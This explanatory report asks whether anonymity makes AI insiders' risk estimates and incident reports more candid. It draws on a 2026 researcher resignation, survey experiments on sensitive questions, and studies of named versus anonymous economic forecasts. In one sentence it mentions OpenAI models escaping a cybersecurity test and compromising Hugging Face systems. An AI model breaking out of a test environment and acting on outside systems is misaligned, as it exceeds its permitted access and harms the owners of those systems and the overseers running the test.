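# Does anonymity make expert and insider reports about AI risk more candid?

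## What does anonymity hide, and what would a candid report be?

Much of what the public and governments know about the dangers of advanced AI comes from the people who study or build it. Sometimes they give a number, such as an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Sometimes they describe an event, such as a safety test that a company cut short. Some of their listeners can hire, promote, fund, praise, dismiss or sue them, and they usually know it. Anonymity has long been used to reduce this pressure. If listeners cannot tell who made a statement, they cannot reward or punish the speaker for it, so the speaker has one less reason to slant it.

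In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported the accusation in its title. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", yet he hears the same people express fear. This is weak evidence, because it is one man's memory of private conversations with people he does not name. Soon afterwards Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied under his own name that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Coxon's account would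 lead one to expect such a figure only in private. Hubinger's post shows what he was willing to say publicly, but not what he would have written anonymously.

### Who knows the name

In everyday use "anonymous" covers several arrangements, which protect the speaker from different people.

| Kind of report | What the recipient knows | What the employer and colleagues know | What the public knows |
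|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed | The name | The name, once the report reaches them | The name, if somebody publishes the report |
| Confidential | The name, which the recipient promises not to reveal | No name, if the recipient keeps the promise | No name, on the same condition |
| Anonymous | No name | No name | No name |
| Verified anonymity | The author's group, such as a company's staff, which someone has confirmed | The group only | The group only |

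The same statement can be both a confidential report and a case of verified anonymity. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. If the reporter knows a source's name, that source has made a confidential report, which is also verified anonymity for readers who take the reporter's word that the source works at the company.

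Anna Wang, on Anthropic's technical staff, agreed with Coxon in a post that Zeteo also collected, and added that she was writing "in personal capacity". The phrase separates her opinion from the company's but doesn't hide her identity from the company. Even a report with no name on it may protect its author less than it seems to, because of re-identification, which means working out who wrote something from its content, style or context. For example, if only four people saw a safety lapse, their employer can narrow the search to those four.

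### Candour, accuracy and the number of reports

In this report, "candid" means close to what the author believes, and "accurate" means close to the truth. A less candid report can be more accurate. Suppose a researcher believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% but says 15% to avoid alarming anyone. If the best possible estimate was 10%, the understatement brought the answer closer to it. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time for the score to be useful, so candour is about the most a questioner can hope for in such forecasts. But an investigator with access to a company's records can check an account of a safety lapse there.

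Candid people also disagree. Coxon said that incidents such as one in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at the AI start-up Hugging Face, had helped prompt him to speak. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, about the incidents. Dinaburg called them generally "security incidents" and thought better security practice was the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and granted that alignment looks harder than his own work. Both men appear to be candid, but they interpret the same events differently and would still disagree if they spoke anonymously.

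Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, made a related distinction between what people at the two companies believe and whether they are right. He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people there commonly think, because Coxon had worked at both. But Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, and he regarded part of what Coxon said as speculation outside Coxon's expertise.

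The number of reports that come in is a third quantity, and it is easily mistaken for candour. Morales and Samahita distinguish people who voice an opinion they do not hold from people who prefer to say nothing. Silence can distort a survey even when every answer is honest. Suppose that five of ten employees put the risk at 5% and the other five put it at 30%. If all of the first group but only one of the second answer a named survey, the average is about 9%. If all ten answer an anonymous survey, the average is 17.5%, although nobody has changed their estimate. The named survey's average is lower because of nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. Anonymity can reduce this bias without making any individual more candid.

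Some people have no definite number to be candid about. Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote around the same time that he did not know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", though he found the pace of development frightening. If a questionnaire requires a percentage, someone in that position will give one, but the wording of the question may affect the answer more than any fear of their employer.

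### Why the distortion can run either way

Reputational distortion is the gap between what people believe and what they report that comes from concern about how others will judge them. The familiar worry is that people will understate the risk, because an employee may not want to look disloyal and a researcher may not want to look like a crank. Speaking out can bring penalties. Marcus described people trying to "assassinate Coxon's character" with falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a political operative. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, also reported a financial cost, although Coxon paid it for leaving rather than for speaking.

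People can also benefit from raising alarm. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, said that Coxon's posts had an audience of 100 million people. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, partly explained that reach by saying that "fear sells", but described Coxon as unaware of what was coming. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Drake Thomas, on Anthropic's technical staff, had already denied any such motive and said that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

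None of this settles whether insiders exaggerate. The sales-pitch argument shows that a company could profit from its employees' alarm, but not whether the employees are less alarmed in private. Thomas made the denial by name to a large audience, so it is subject to the same pressures that are in dispute.

Survey researchers call misreporting that makes the speaker look good "socially desirable responding". *Polling Inferences* notes that it is common where virtues and stigmas are well known. With AI risk, the desirable answer depends on who is listening. A 30% risk estimate might embarrass an employee in front of investors but earn respect from worried safety researchers.

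### A simple model

A little algebra keeps these pressures apart. Let b be the speaker's belief, n the answer that the audience expects, and r the report. The speaker chooses r to minimise

(r − b)² + λ(r − n)²

The first term is the discomfort of saying something one does not believe. The second is the price of departing from the expected answer, and λ sets how heavily that price weighs. Setting the derivative, 2(r − b) + 2λ(r − n), to zero gives

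r = (b + λn)/(1 + λ)

With b = 20% and n = 5%, a λ of zero yields the candid 20%. At λ = 0.5 the report falls to 15%, and at λ = 2 to 10%. A negative λ stands for a reward for standing out, such as the notice that a forecaster may win with an unusual forecast. At λ = −0.25 the report rises to 25%. (The formula holds only while λ stays above −1. Beyond that point the reward for being different outruns the cost of misreporting, and the speaker would always prefer a more extreme answer.)

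The distortion, r − b, is λ(n − b)/(1 + λ), so it grows with the distance between the speaker's belief and the expected answer, and is zero when they match. Distortions can cancel in an average. If two researchers both believe 20%, and one reports 15% out of caution while the other reports 25% for attention, their named answers average 20%, as their anonymous answers would. A comparison of averages would then find no effect of anonymity, even though both named answers were distorted.

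Overstatement can come from conforming to an anxious group as well as from a taste for standing out. With n = 50% and λ = 0.5, the researcher who believes 20% reports 30%. The expected answer can also change quickly. Zeteo, surprised by how many serving employees agreed with Coxon within 72 hours, asked what had taken them so long. Coxon's post may have raised n. If the expected answer rises from 5% to 20%, a speaker with λ = 0.5 goes from reporting 15% to reporting 20% with no change of belief. Or the attention, such as the 40 million views of Hubinger's reply, may have pushed λ below zero for some of them. We can't distinguish these explanations from the posts alone.

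*An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2018) models a similar trade-off. It makes a person's expressed opinion a weighted average of their private opinion and the opinion that others seem to hold. The weight on the private opinion, called resilience, equals 1/(1 + λ) in the notation above, so λ = 0.5 means a resilience of two thirds. The model restricts resilience to values between 0 and 1, so it covers conformity but not rewards for dissent. As one sign that the gap between private and expressed opinions matters, the paper cites a finding that over a third of jurors in criminal trials would have privately voted against their own jury's decision.

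An experiment on a different subject also found such a gap. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) promised one group of college students anonymity and hinted to another that their answers might not stay private. The two groups reported different attitudes on sensitive political questions, and the second group's answers were less informative, by 30 to 50 percent according to Orlando, writing for Bocconi University, where Braghieri teaches. The experiment shows that λ can differ from zero among students in California, but it doesn't estimate λ for AI researchers.

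A listener who knew λ and n could undo the shading. With λ = 0.5 and n = 5%, a report of 15% implies a belief of 20%. But a listener who doesn't know them can't distinguish that speaker from one who believes 15% and does not care what anyone thinks, or from one who believes 12.5% and enjoys attention. In the model in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants but fears being taken for someone biased towards one decision, and so has a reputational reason to lie. If the fear is strong enough, the adviser conveys no information. A safety researcher who plays down an alarming result to avoid being thought an alarmist is in much the same position.

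### What anonymity changes

In the model, hiding the name moves λ towards zero, but only for an audience that cannot identify the speaker. (It may also reduce the effort people put into an answer, which the model ignores.) Most speakers have several audiences, and the formula can include a penalty term for each. Suppose the researcher who believes 20% faces an employer who expects 5% and colleagues who expect 50%, with λ = 0.5 for both. The report is 23.75%, close to the belief, because the two audiences pull it in opposite directions. If the name is hidden from the employer alone, the report rises to 30%. Partial anonymity makes this speaker less candid, so the effect of an anonymous channel depends heavily on which audiences it hides the name from.

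Resigning also weakens an employer's hold over what someone says, without hiding their name. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and, as Fortune (2023) recounted, could then warn about AI without considering the effect on the company. In a 2024 video, Hinton put the existential risk above 50% but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less", and offered 10 to 20% after taking into account the views of everybody he knew. This looks like an instance of the formula, with a high b and a lower n, but Hinton's stated reason was that other people's opinions are evidence. If so, he was averaging to form a considered belief, and he would have given the same 10 to 20% in an anonymous questionnaire.

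Anonymity does not change b. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. That belief may be correct, but it is also comfortable for someone with a salary and shares. If researchers have deceived themselves into it because it is comfortable, their anonymous answers will reflect the same self-deception.

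Anonymity also doesn't remove errors that colleagues share. In a model by Ye and colleagues, each person's private opinion moves towards what others say aloud, so when some people shade their views, others gradually come to believe the shaded version sincerely. Suppose the senior staff at a laboratory all believe the risk is 20% but say 15%. A newcomer who learns about the risk mainly from them may come to believe something near 15%, and will report that candidly whether named or anonymous.

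## Do people tell the truth more often when nobody can identify them?

In the model above, hiding a speaker's name moves λ, the weight on other people's expectations, towards zero. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to two groups, giving both the same questionnaire, and promising anonymity to only one. Any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from the promise. The experiments below mostly concern embarrassing behaviour, such as cheating and drug use, or sensitive political opinions. Most participants were students, and none of the experiments covered AI.

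### How much more people admit

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave 155 undergraduates a questionnaire under either anonymity or confidentiality. They had independent evidence of whether 79 of the students had cheated. Among those who had, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap, but the sample is small, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. If all 79 had cheated, with half in each condition, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way. If only 40 had cheated, it would be about 27 points.

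The researchers promised both groups some protection. Three quarters of the cheaters in the confidential group still denied cheating, even though the researchers had promised not to reveal their names. An AI company employee who talks to a journalist off the record relies on a similar promise. But the employee usually chooses the journalist, and may trust that person more than a student trusts a stranger with a questionnaire.

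Ong and Weiss also varied whether students read that a behaviour was common or rare, but this made no difference. In the model's terms, they were trying to shift n, the expected answer. Perhaps the students didn't believe what they read, or perhaps students who cheat worry more about who might punish them than about how many others cheat.

*Effects of Anonymity, Gender, and Erotophilia on the Quality of Data* (Durant, Carey and Schroder, 2002) had a larger sample but no independent evidence of what the students had done. The researchers randomly assigned 155 men and 203 women to anonymous or confidential questionnaires about drug use, sex and illegal activity. Students in the confidential group reported these behaviours less often, found the questions more threatening, and were more likely to give up before the end. A path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate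 step, suggested that this sense of threat explained why these students skipped questions and gave up more often.

Durant and colleagues concluded that anonymity improves data quality, by which they meant fewer refusals and fewer abandoned questionnaires. Some of the gap in reported behaviour may therefore be nonresponse bias, if the students with the most to hide were the most likely to give up.

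*Comparison of Anonymous Versus Confidential Survey Procedures* (2006) found that anonymity had little effect on the answers of 704 Dutch adolescents, most of them 16 or 17. Most health measures did not differ significantly between the anonymous and confidential groups. The confidential group reported less drinking and, among boys, less aggression, but these effects were small. A plausible reason is that a teenager who admits to drinking risks less than an undergraduate who admits to cheating, so λ was already near zero and anonymity could hardly lower it.

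Anonymity can also produce more flattering answers. In *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* (1999), anonymous participants scored lower on a measure of socially desirable responding, but reported higher self-esteem and less social anxiety than identifiable participants. Maybe people feel they should be modest when their name is attached. Or being identifiable may have made participants more anxious at that moment, in which case both groups were telling the truth.

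### How carelessness can pass for honesty

*Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies of college students that tested whether more admissions mean more honesty, as researchers have often assumed. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also increased satisficing, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to get past the question.

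Their explanation is that being identifiable gives people a reason to distort their answers, because others may think badly of them, but also a reason to take care, because they may have to justify what they wrote. A student who expects to have to justify an answer will read the question properly and search their memory. Anonymity weakens both motives, so answers can become less distorted but also more careless.

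This could produce more admissions and less accuracy at the same time. Suppose that 10 students out of 100 have broken a rule. On a named questionnaire, five of them admit it and everyone else answers no, so there are five admissions and five wrong answers. On an anonymous questionnaire, nobody lies, but a fifth of the students tick yes or no at random. Eight of the rule-breakers answer carefully and admit it, and one of the two careless ones ticks yes by chance. Among the 90 who kept the rule, 18 are careless and nine of those tick yes. That makes 18 admissions, more than three times as many as on the named questionnaire, and ten wrong answers, twice as many.

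More generally, let p be the share of people who did the thing, Δa the rise in the share of them who admit it, and Δf the rise in the share of everyone else who wrongly claim it. Anonymity reduces the number of wrong answers only if

pΔa > (1 − p)Δf

In the example, Δa is 40 points and Δf is 10, so the left side is 4 points and the right side is 9. The rarer the behaviour, the less carelessness it takes to cancel the gain. This is a problem for anyone asking about serious misconduct, if that misconduct is rare.

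The inequality also shows that the results from Ong and Weiss and from Lelkes and colleagues needn't conflict. Admissions among cheaters rose by 49 points (Δa). If half the students had cheated, false confessions would also have to rise by 49 points to cancel that increase, which is hard to believe. If only a tenth had cheated, a rise of about 5.4 points would be enough.

Careless answers do much less harm in a large survey of numerical estimates, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, than in a single anonymous warning. Suppose 100 researchers all believe the chance is 20% but say 15% when named. Under anonymity they stop understating it, but they answer hastily and typically miss their own considered view by ten points in either direction. Each answer is now less reliable, but the average of all 100 will typically be off by only about one point because the random errors largely cancel.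 Averaging the named answers would not remove the five-point understatement, because all the researchers share it.

Careless errors stop cancelling out near the ends of the scale. A respondent who thinks a risk has a 1% probability can accidentally give an answer 20 points too high, but at most one point too low. Carelessness therefore raises the average when most people think a risk is tiny, so a higher average among anonymous respondents could reflect carelessness instead of candour.

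It is uncertain how far the student results apply to AI researchers. Students often fill in questionnaires for course credit or a few dollars and may not care about the results, so they may pay attention largely because they could be held to their answers. A researcher who has worried about AI for years may answer carefully even when anonymous. An AI company employee also has more to lose from a frank answer than most students do. Both differences would make anonymity more useful among AI staff than among students, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested here. A busy engineer could easily answer a long survey as carelessly as a student.

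### What the records show

The best evidence on misreporting comes from studies that can check each respondent's answer against a record. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review published through the University of Bonn, gathers such studies. It includes only those with individual records because a survey's total can match the official figure even when individual answers are false, if false confessions offset false denials.

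For each behaviour in their review, Bursztyn and colleagues compared how often people who had done it denied it with how often people who hadn't done it claimed they had. For undesirable behaviours, false denials were far more common than false confessions. When Markhof and colleagues checked Ugandan businesses' answers about tax, 85% of the evaders denied evading. For desirable behaviours, such as voting, false claims were more common than false denials. Random mistakes alone would not reliably favour the respectable answer, so Bursztyn and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the wish to look good.

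This confirms that the problem anonymity is meant to solve is real and sometimes enormous, but it also suggests that anonymity will solve only part of it. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives for misreporting: fear of material consequences such as losing a job, concern about what others will think, and the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. Respondents who trust that they are anonymous can set aside the first two, but the third still applies when nobody else can link them to their answers.

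Surveys of sexual behaviour suggest that anonymity doesn't always make people answer honestly. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* (King, 2022) reports several studies in which people's anonymous answers still correlated with their need to respond in a culturally approved way. King also notes that researchers in this field generally have no records to check answers against and have relied on anonymity to secure honest ones. If that assumption is wrong, researchers can hold it for a long time because they couldn't detect the error from their data.

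Bursztyn and colleagues find only limited evidence that promises of anonymity make people more truthful. People seem readier to admit drug use or tax evasion when assured of anonymity, but when Barmettler and colleagues hid participants' identities from the experimenters in games about sharing money, behaviour didn't change significantly. The promise is also what economists call "cheap talk", because researchers can make it whether or not they intend to keep it. A respondent who distrusts the researcher has no particular reason to believe it. That distrust may be sensible, since worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many researchers recruit participants, looked anonymous but could reveal who the workers were.

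Lengthy promises of privacy can backfire by making people think the next question is dangerous, so Bursztyn and colleagues advise researchers to keep them brief. But in the experiment by Durant and colleagues, the anonymous students found the questions less threatening than the other students did. More elaborate protection can also cause errors. In the Ugandan tax study, a method that hid each firm's answer within a count of several items raised the share of confessions that were false from 5% to about 18%, apparently because it confused people.

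During Norway's 2019 local elections, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form, then checked their answers against voting records. Bursztyn and colleagues give the rate of false claims to have voted as 4.2% in telephone interviews and 2.8% on the web, with false denials at 0.3% in both. Removing the interviewer therefore reduced false claims without increasing false denials. But the web respondents weren't anonymous. Researchers generally need to know who gave an answer to check it against a record, which is one reason good evidence on fully anonymous answers is scarce.

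### Private opinions and public ones

Researchers can't check opinions against a record, so they need another way to test whether anonymous opinions are more truthful. In the experiment on Californian students mentioned above, Braghieri tested whether answers given in private predicted students' behaviour better than answers given in view of others.

The students rated their agreement with ten sensitive statements and five uncontroversial ones on a scale from 0 to 10. Those in the private group read that nobody, including the research team, would match their answers to their identity. Those in the public group read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that they needn't type their names because the laboratory's system already had them. (In fact Braghieri removed the names before passing the answers on.)

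In the first wave, at Santa Barbara in 2019, the public group's answers to the sensitive statements were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the socially acceptable end than the private group's. That is about half a point on the scale, or a quarter of the gap between liberal students and the rest when they answered privately. Answers to the uncontroversial statements did not differ significantly. Across all three waves, the average shift for the sensitive statements was only about 0.13 standard deviations, so the first wave's figure was probably too high.

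A shift in the average answer doesn't necessarily destroy information, because listeners who know how much each speaker adjusts their answers can correct for it. Braghieri tested whether students' answers had lost information by comparing them with facts about the students that the treatment couldn't affect. Before the random assignment, each student had described their politics and decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a women's organisation. Two weeks after the survey, the students could anonymously sign a petition for compulsory sexual harassment training. Braghieri calculated the mutual information between the answers and these facts, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the first wave, it was 25 to 50% lower in the public group.

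Most of the loss of information came from what Braghieri calls scrambling. Students differ in how much they change their answers in public, so listeners can't tell an altered answer from an honest one. Pooling, where many people give the same socially approved answer, mattered less. The public answers looked much like the private ones with random noise added.

So visibility made the answers noisier in this experiment, whereas anonymity made them less accurate in the studies by Lelkes and colleagues. The difference may be due to the tasks, since moving a slider to give an opinion on a policy takes little effort and leaves a careless person less to get wrong. Braghieri also screened out students who rushed through a preliminary quiz and dropped the fastest 5% of survey respondents, although keeping that 5% barely changed the results. An experiment that removes careless people will tend to show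 the benefits of anonymity more clearly than its drawbacks.

As the model predicts, the shift was largest among students whose views differed most from those prevailing on campus. In the first wave, moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, and the gap between the two groups was one and a half times as wide in private as in public. In *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando describes the same pattern in the published study, where independents and Republicans conformed more than Democrats.

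A second experiment tested whether listeners can correct for the way people adjust their answers in public. Braghieri showed other students the public answers and rewarded them for accurate guesses about the private ones. They guessed the averages fairly well. But most didn't realize that political leaning was the main difference between students who adjusted their answers and those who didn't, and many wrongly expected larger shifts from men and from white students. As a result, they treated agreement with certain statements as much stronger evidence of a speaker's politics than it was. Similarly, people who know that AI insiders adjust their public statements may still be wrong about which insiders do it.

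Braghieri's method also has the advantage of testing only whether private answers predict behaviour better, without assuming that they were honest. The same test could apply to AI. Suppose an anonymous survey of a company's staff produced twice as many reports of skipped safety tests as a named one. The higher number alone would not show that the anonymous reports were more accurate, but an investigator could check both sets against the company's test logs. If anonymous staff instead gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction, no log could be used to check them. The nearest substitute would be to test whether the anonymous estimates predicted better than named ones which staff later turned down shares, moved to safety work or resigned.

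## Do economic forecasters predict differently when their names are published?

Economic forecasts can be checked against official figures. When an economist forecasts next year's growth in December, the official figure arrives about thirteen months later. Several organisations have collected such forecasts for decades, and some publish the name of the forecaster or their firm beside each number while others withhold it. Unlike student questionnaires, these forecasts can show whether professionals whose careers depend on looking competent change their numbers when the public can see who gave them, and whether the changes make the numbers less accurate.

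Economists have two main theories about how forecasters change their forecasts when their names are published. One is that they move towards the consensus, meaning the average forecast, and the other is that they move away from it.

### Why reputation can pull forecasts together

In the model in the first section, departing from the expected answer carried a price, but the model did not explain where the price came from. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that it can arise even when clients don't value agreement at all and only want to know who is well informed. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, review the argument. Everyone has the same public information, which points to growth of μ. Each forecaster also has private evidence, such as the output of their own model of the economy, which points to growth of s. The forecaster's best estimate is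 an average of the two, weighted by ν, the precision of the public information, and τ, the precision of the private evidence:

E = (νμ + τs)/(ν + τ)

If public information points to growth of 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and both are equally precise, the best estimate is 3%. A client who trusts the forecaster to be honest can infer from a forecast of 3% that the private evidence points to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so the client will probably conclude a year later that the evidence was a point too high. If the forecaster says 2.5% instead, the client will infer that the evidence points to 3%, which is the growth the forecaster expects, so the forecaster can look better informed by giving a worse forecast.

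Clients who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. If forecasters care only about reputation, they can then credibly communicate whether their evidence is above or below the consensus, but not how far, which leaves much of what they know unreported.

### Why publicity can push forecasts apart

*Business Week* used to print its annual survey of forecasts with a photograph of the economist whose previous forecast had been the most accurate, and the publisher of the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held a yearly dinner for its winner. Reporters had little reason to embarrass the least accurate forecaster, since the surveys relied on firms volunteering their forecasts. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, models what happens when forecasters compete for this kind of publicity and those who are right must share it.

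Suppose ten forecasters all believe growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If they care only about the prize, they will split as follows.

| Forecast | Probability of being right | Forecasters who choose it | Share of the prize each can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1 |
| 3% | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 |

If all ten forecast 2%, each can expect only 0.06 of the prize, whereas anyone who moves to 1% has a 0.2 chance of winning all of it. People keep moving until nobody can gain by it. Once two people are at 1%, a third could expect only about 0.067 of the prize by joining them, so the remaining six stay at 2%. In general, the number of people making each forecast is proportional to its probability.

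All ten forecasters have the same best estimate, 2%, which is also the average of their forecasts. A reader would think they disagreed, because four of them deliberately gave less accurate forecasts. The expected squared error is 0.4 for a forecast of 2% and 1.4 for a forecast of 1% or 3%.

Forecasters will stray less from the best estimate if their employers also care about accuracy. If a forecaster loses a twentieth of the prize for straying by a point, eight of the ten give the best estimate, one goes a point lower and one a point higher. Laster and colleagues therefore expected the most extreme forecasts to come from people whose income depends most on publicity.

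In a model by Marinovic and colleagues that includes both motives, forecasters are honest only if the two cancel out. Anonymity should weaken both. Anonymous forecasts should therefore be more spread out if publishing names mainly encourages conformity (a positive λ in the earlier model), and closer together if it mainly encourages a contest (a negative λ).

### What named forecasters do

Laster and colleagues tested their theory on 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms gave to *Blue Chip* between 1976 and 1995. Among the 38 firms with long enough records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period, and the consensus error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did so in both. Forecasts changed little from one month to the next, so a firm that wanted only accuracy could have copied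 the consensus from the previous issue, but many firms regularly made forecasts far from it.

Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, tended to stray furthest from the consensus, while banks and industrial corporations, which might be expected to value accuracy more, tended to stay closest. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found a similar pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, which names both the economists and their employers. They used interest rate forecasts from 1982 to 2002 and exchange rate forecasts from 1989 to 2002. Both results fit the contest theory, but people with unusual views may also be more likely to work for themselves, in which case their forecasts could be both extreme and candid.

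Marinovic and colleagues estimated the size of the exaggeration from *Business Week* forecasts for 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.13 for an honest forecaster. If the public information pointed to 2% and someone's own evidence to 5%, the honest forecast would be about 2.4% and the published one about 2.8%. But the estimate can't separate showing off from overconfidence. A forecaster who sincerely overrates their model would also give their own evidence too much weight, even in an anonymous survey.

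Age might help to tell the explanations apart, because veterans have less to prove than newcomers who are still building a reputation. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters became more radical and significantly less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to Mitchell and Pearce, Lamont used *Business Week*'s annual forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment, and also found that forecasters who owned their own firms were more radical. Lamont took the results as a sign that reputation shapes forecasts. But some forecasters may just get worse with age, and their errors would move them away from the consensus and make them less accurate without any strategy.

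### Surveys that withhold the names

If forecasters simply get worse with age, the same pattern should appear where nobody publishes their names. The best-known survey of this kind is the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Economists call it anonymous, but the forecasts are confidential in the terms of the first section, since forecasters have code numbers and usually stay on the panel only if their long-run accuracy is satisfactory. Croushore, whose 1993 account Marinovic and colleagues quote, expected this arrangement to let economists take extreme positions they believed in, but also reported the worry that forecasters who aren't accountable would be less accurate.

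Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on this survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark argued that a difference between the two surveys' methods pointed to a broader theory that could explain both findings. Anonymity is an obvious candidate for that difference, because a veteran forecaster can win publicity with an extreme forecast in *Business Week* but not in the anonymous Philadelphia survey.

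Later results make this explanation less convincing. Mitchell and Pearce found no tendency for economists to become more extreme with age in the *Wall Street Journal* survey, although it prints their names, like the survey that had shown this effect. They also cite Pons-Novell's study of unemployment forecasts in the Livingston survey, whose data do not identify respondents by name. Pons-Novell found no age effect there either, but did find the differences between industries that Laster and colleagues had reported and attributed to publicity.

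Comparing the spread of forecasts doesn't settle the question either. Marinovic and colleagues found more dispersion in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in *Business Week*, which fits the idea that names encourage conformity. But their own estimates suggested that the named forecasters were exaggerating, in which case anonymity should have reduced the dispersion. The two panels have different members, so they may simply disagree by different amounts. Some of the spread may also come from the kind of carelessness Lelkes and colleagues found among students, since the Philadelphia data contain outliers so extreme that researchers often remove them.

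A more basic problem with treating the Philadelphia survey as a record of honest opinion, even if it promises complete secrecy, is that panellists often send it forecasts they have already prepared for publication under their own names. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that they do this because preparing a second forecast takes effort, and because they might worry that if they gave the survey a different number, its editor would notice that the public one was strategic.

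Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, presented direct evidence of this copying and looked for signs of strategic behavior in the Philadelphia forecasts. They found that forecasters overreacted to new information overall but underreacted to public information. Forecasters gave the previous quarter's consensus even less weight than other public news, such as the latest official figures, which is consistent with trying to differ from one another. Overconfidence in their own models could explain why they underweighted public information in general, but it less easily explains why they underweighted other people's forecasts even more.

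Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on forecasts that the Federal Reserve makes for its own use and releases only five years later. They found no sign of over- or underreaction. This supports the idea that competition in public causes the bias, although the Fed's forecasters also differ from private ones in ways unrelated to publicity.

Gemmi and Valchev used a fuller version of their model to estimate that forecasters' true beliefs were 20 to 80% less spread out than their reported forecasts. Yet this exaggeration made the consensus forecast 30 to 100% more precise than an average of those true beliefs would have been.

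Exaggerated forecasts can have a more accurate average than honest ones, because honest forecasts all rely on the same public information and averaging cannot remove an error they share. For example, public information might point to 2% growth in a year when forecasters' private evidence averages 4% and growth turns out to be 4%. If everyone gives the two equal weight, the average forecast is 3%. If everyone exaggerates by putting three quarters of the weight on their own evidence, the average is 3.5%. Each forecaster is then typically less accurate than they could be, but many of their individual errors cancel out.

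*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* covers forecasts of 1,317 quarterly company earnings announcements between 2012 and 2014. People who looked at earlier forecasts before making their own were more accurate individually, but the consensus became less accurate because they had discarded some of what only they knew. More candid forecasts can therefore improve the average if people had been copying one another, but make it worse if they had been exaggerating.

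### When Thomson Reuters removed analysts' names

Comparing two surveys means comparing two groups of people, so a better test would take forecasters who already publish under their names and hide the names of only some. The financial data company Thomson Reuters did roughly this on its Eikon platform, where it anonymised earnings forecasts by analysts at 88 brokerage houses. Analysts are often too optimistic about the profits of the companies they follow, and researchers have blamed this partly on brokerages' wish to win banking business from those companies.

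*Anonymous Forecasts*, a study by Lin, Qiang Cheng, Tian Deng and Sterling Huang, compared analysts who became anonymous with those who remained named. After the switch, the anonymous analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate relative to the others'. Comparing the changes in two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. The policy also covered whole brokerages, so the anonymous group was not just analysts who had asked to speak freely.

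The effects were stronger for analysts who were hard to identify through other sources. This is good evidence that the missing names mattered, because a company that can find an analyst's name elsewhere can still reward or punish the analyst. Law (2023), in *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)*, showed how to recover some of the names missing from Thomson Reuters' main forecast database by matching it with records of the same analysts' stock recommendations.

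The effects were also stronger at brokerages that had no banking relationship with the company. This may seem surprising, since a brokerage could lose an existing client. Perhaps a brokerage seeking a company's business relies more on flattering forecasts that the company can trace to it, while one that already has the business is in regular contact with the company anyway. Lin and colleagues concluded that anonymous analysts faced less pressure from their employers to please clients.

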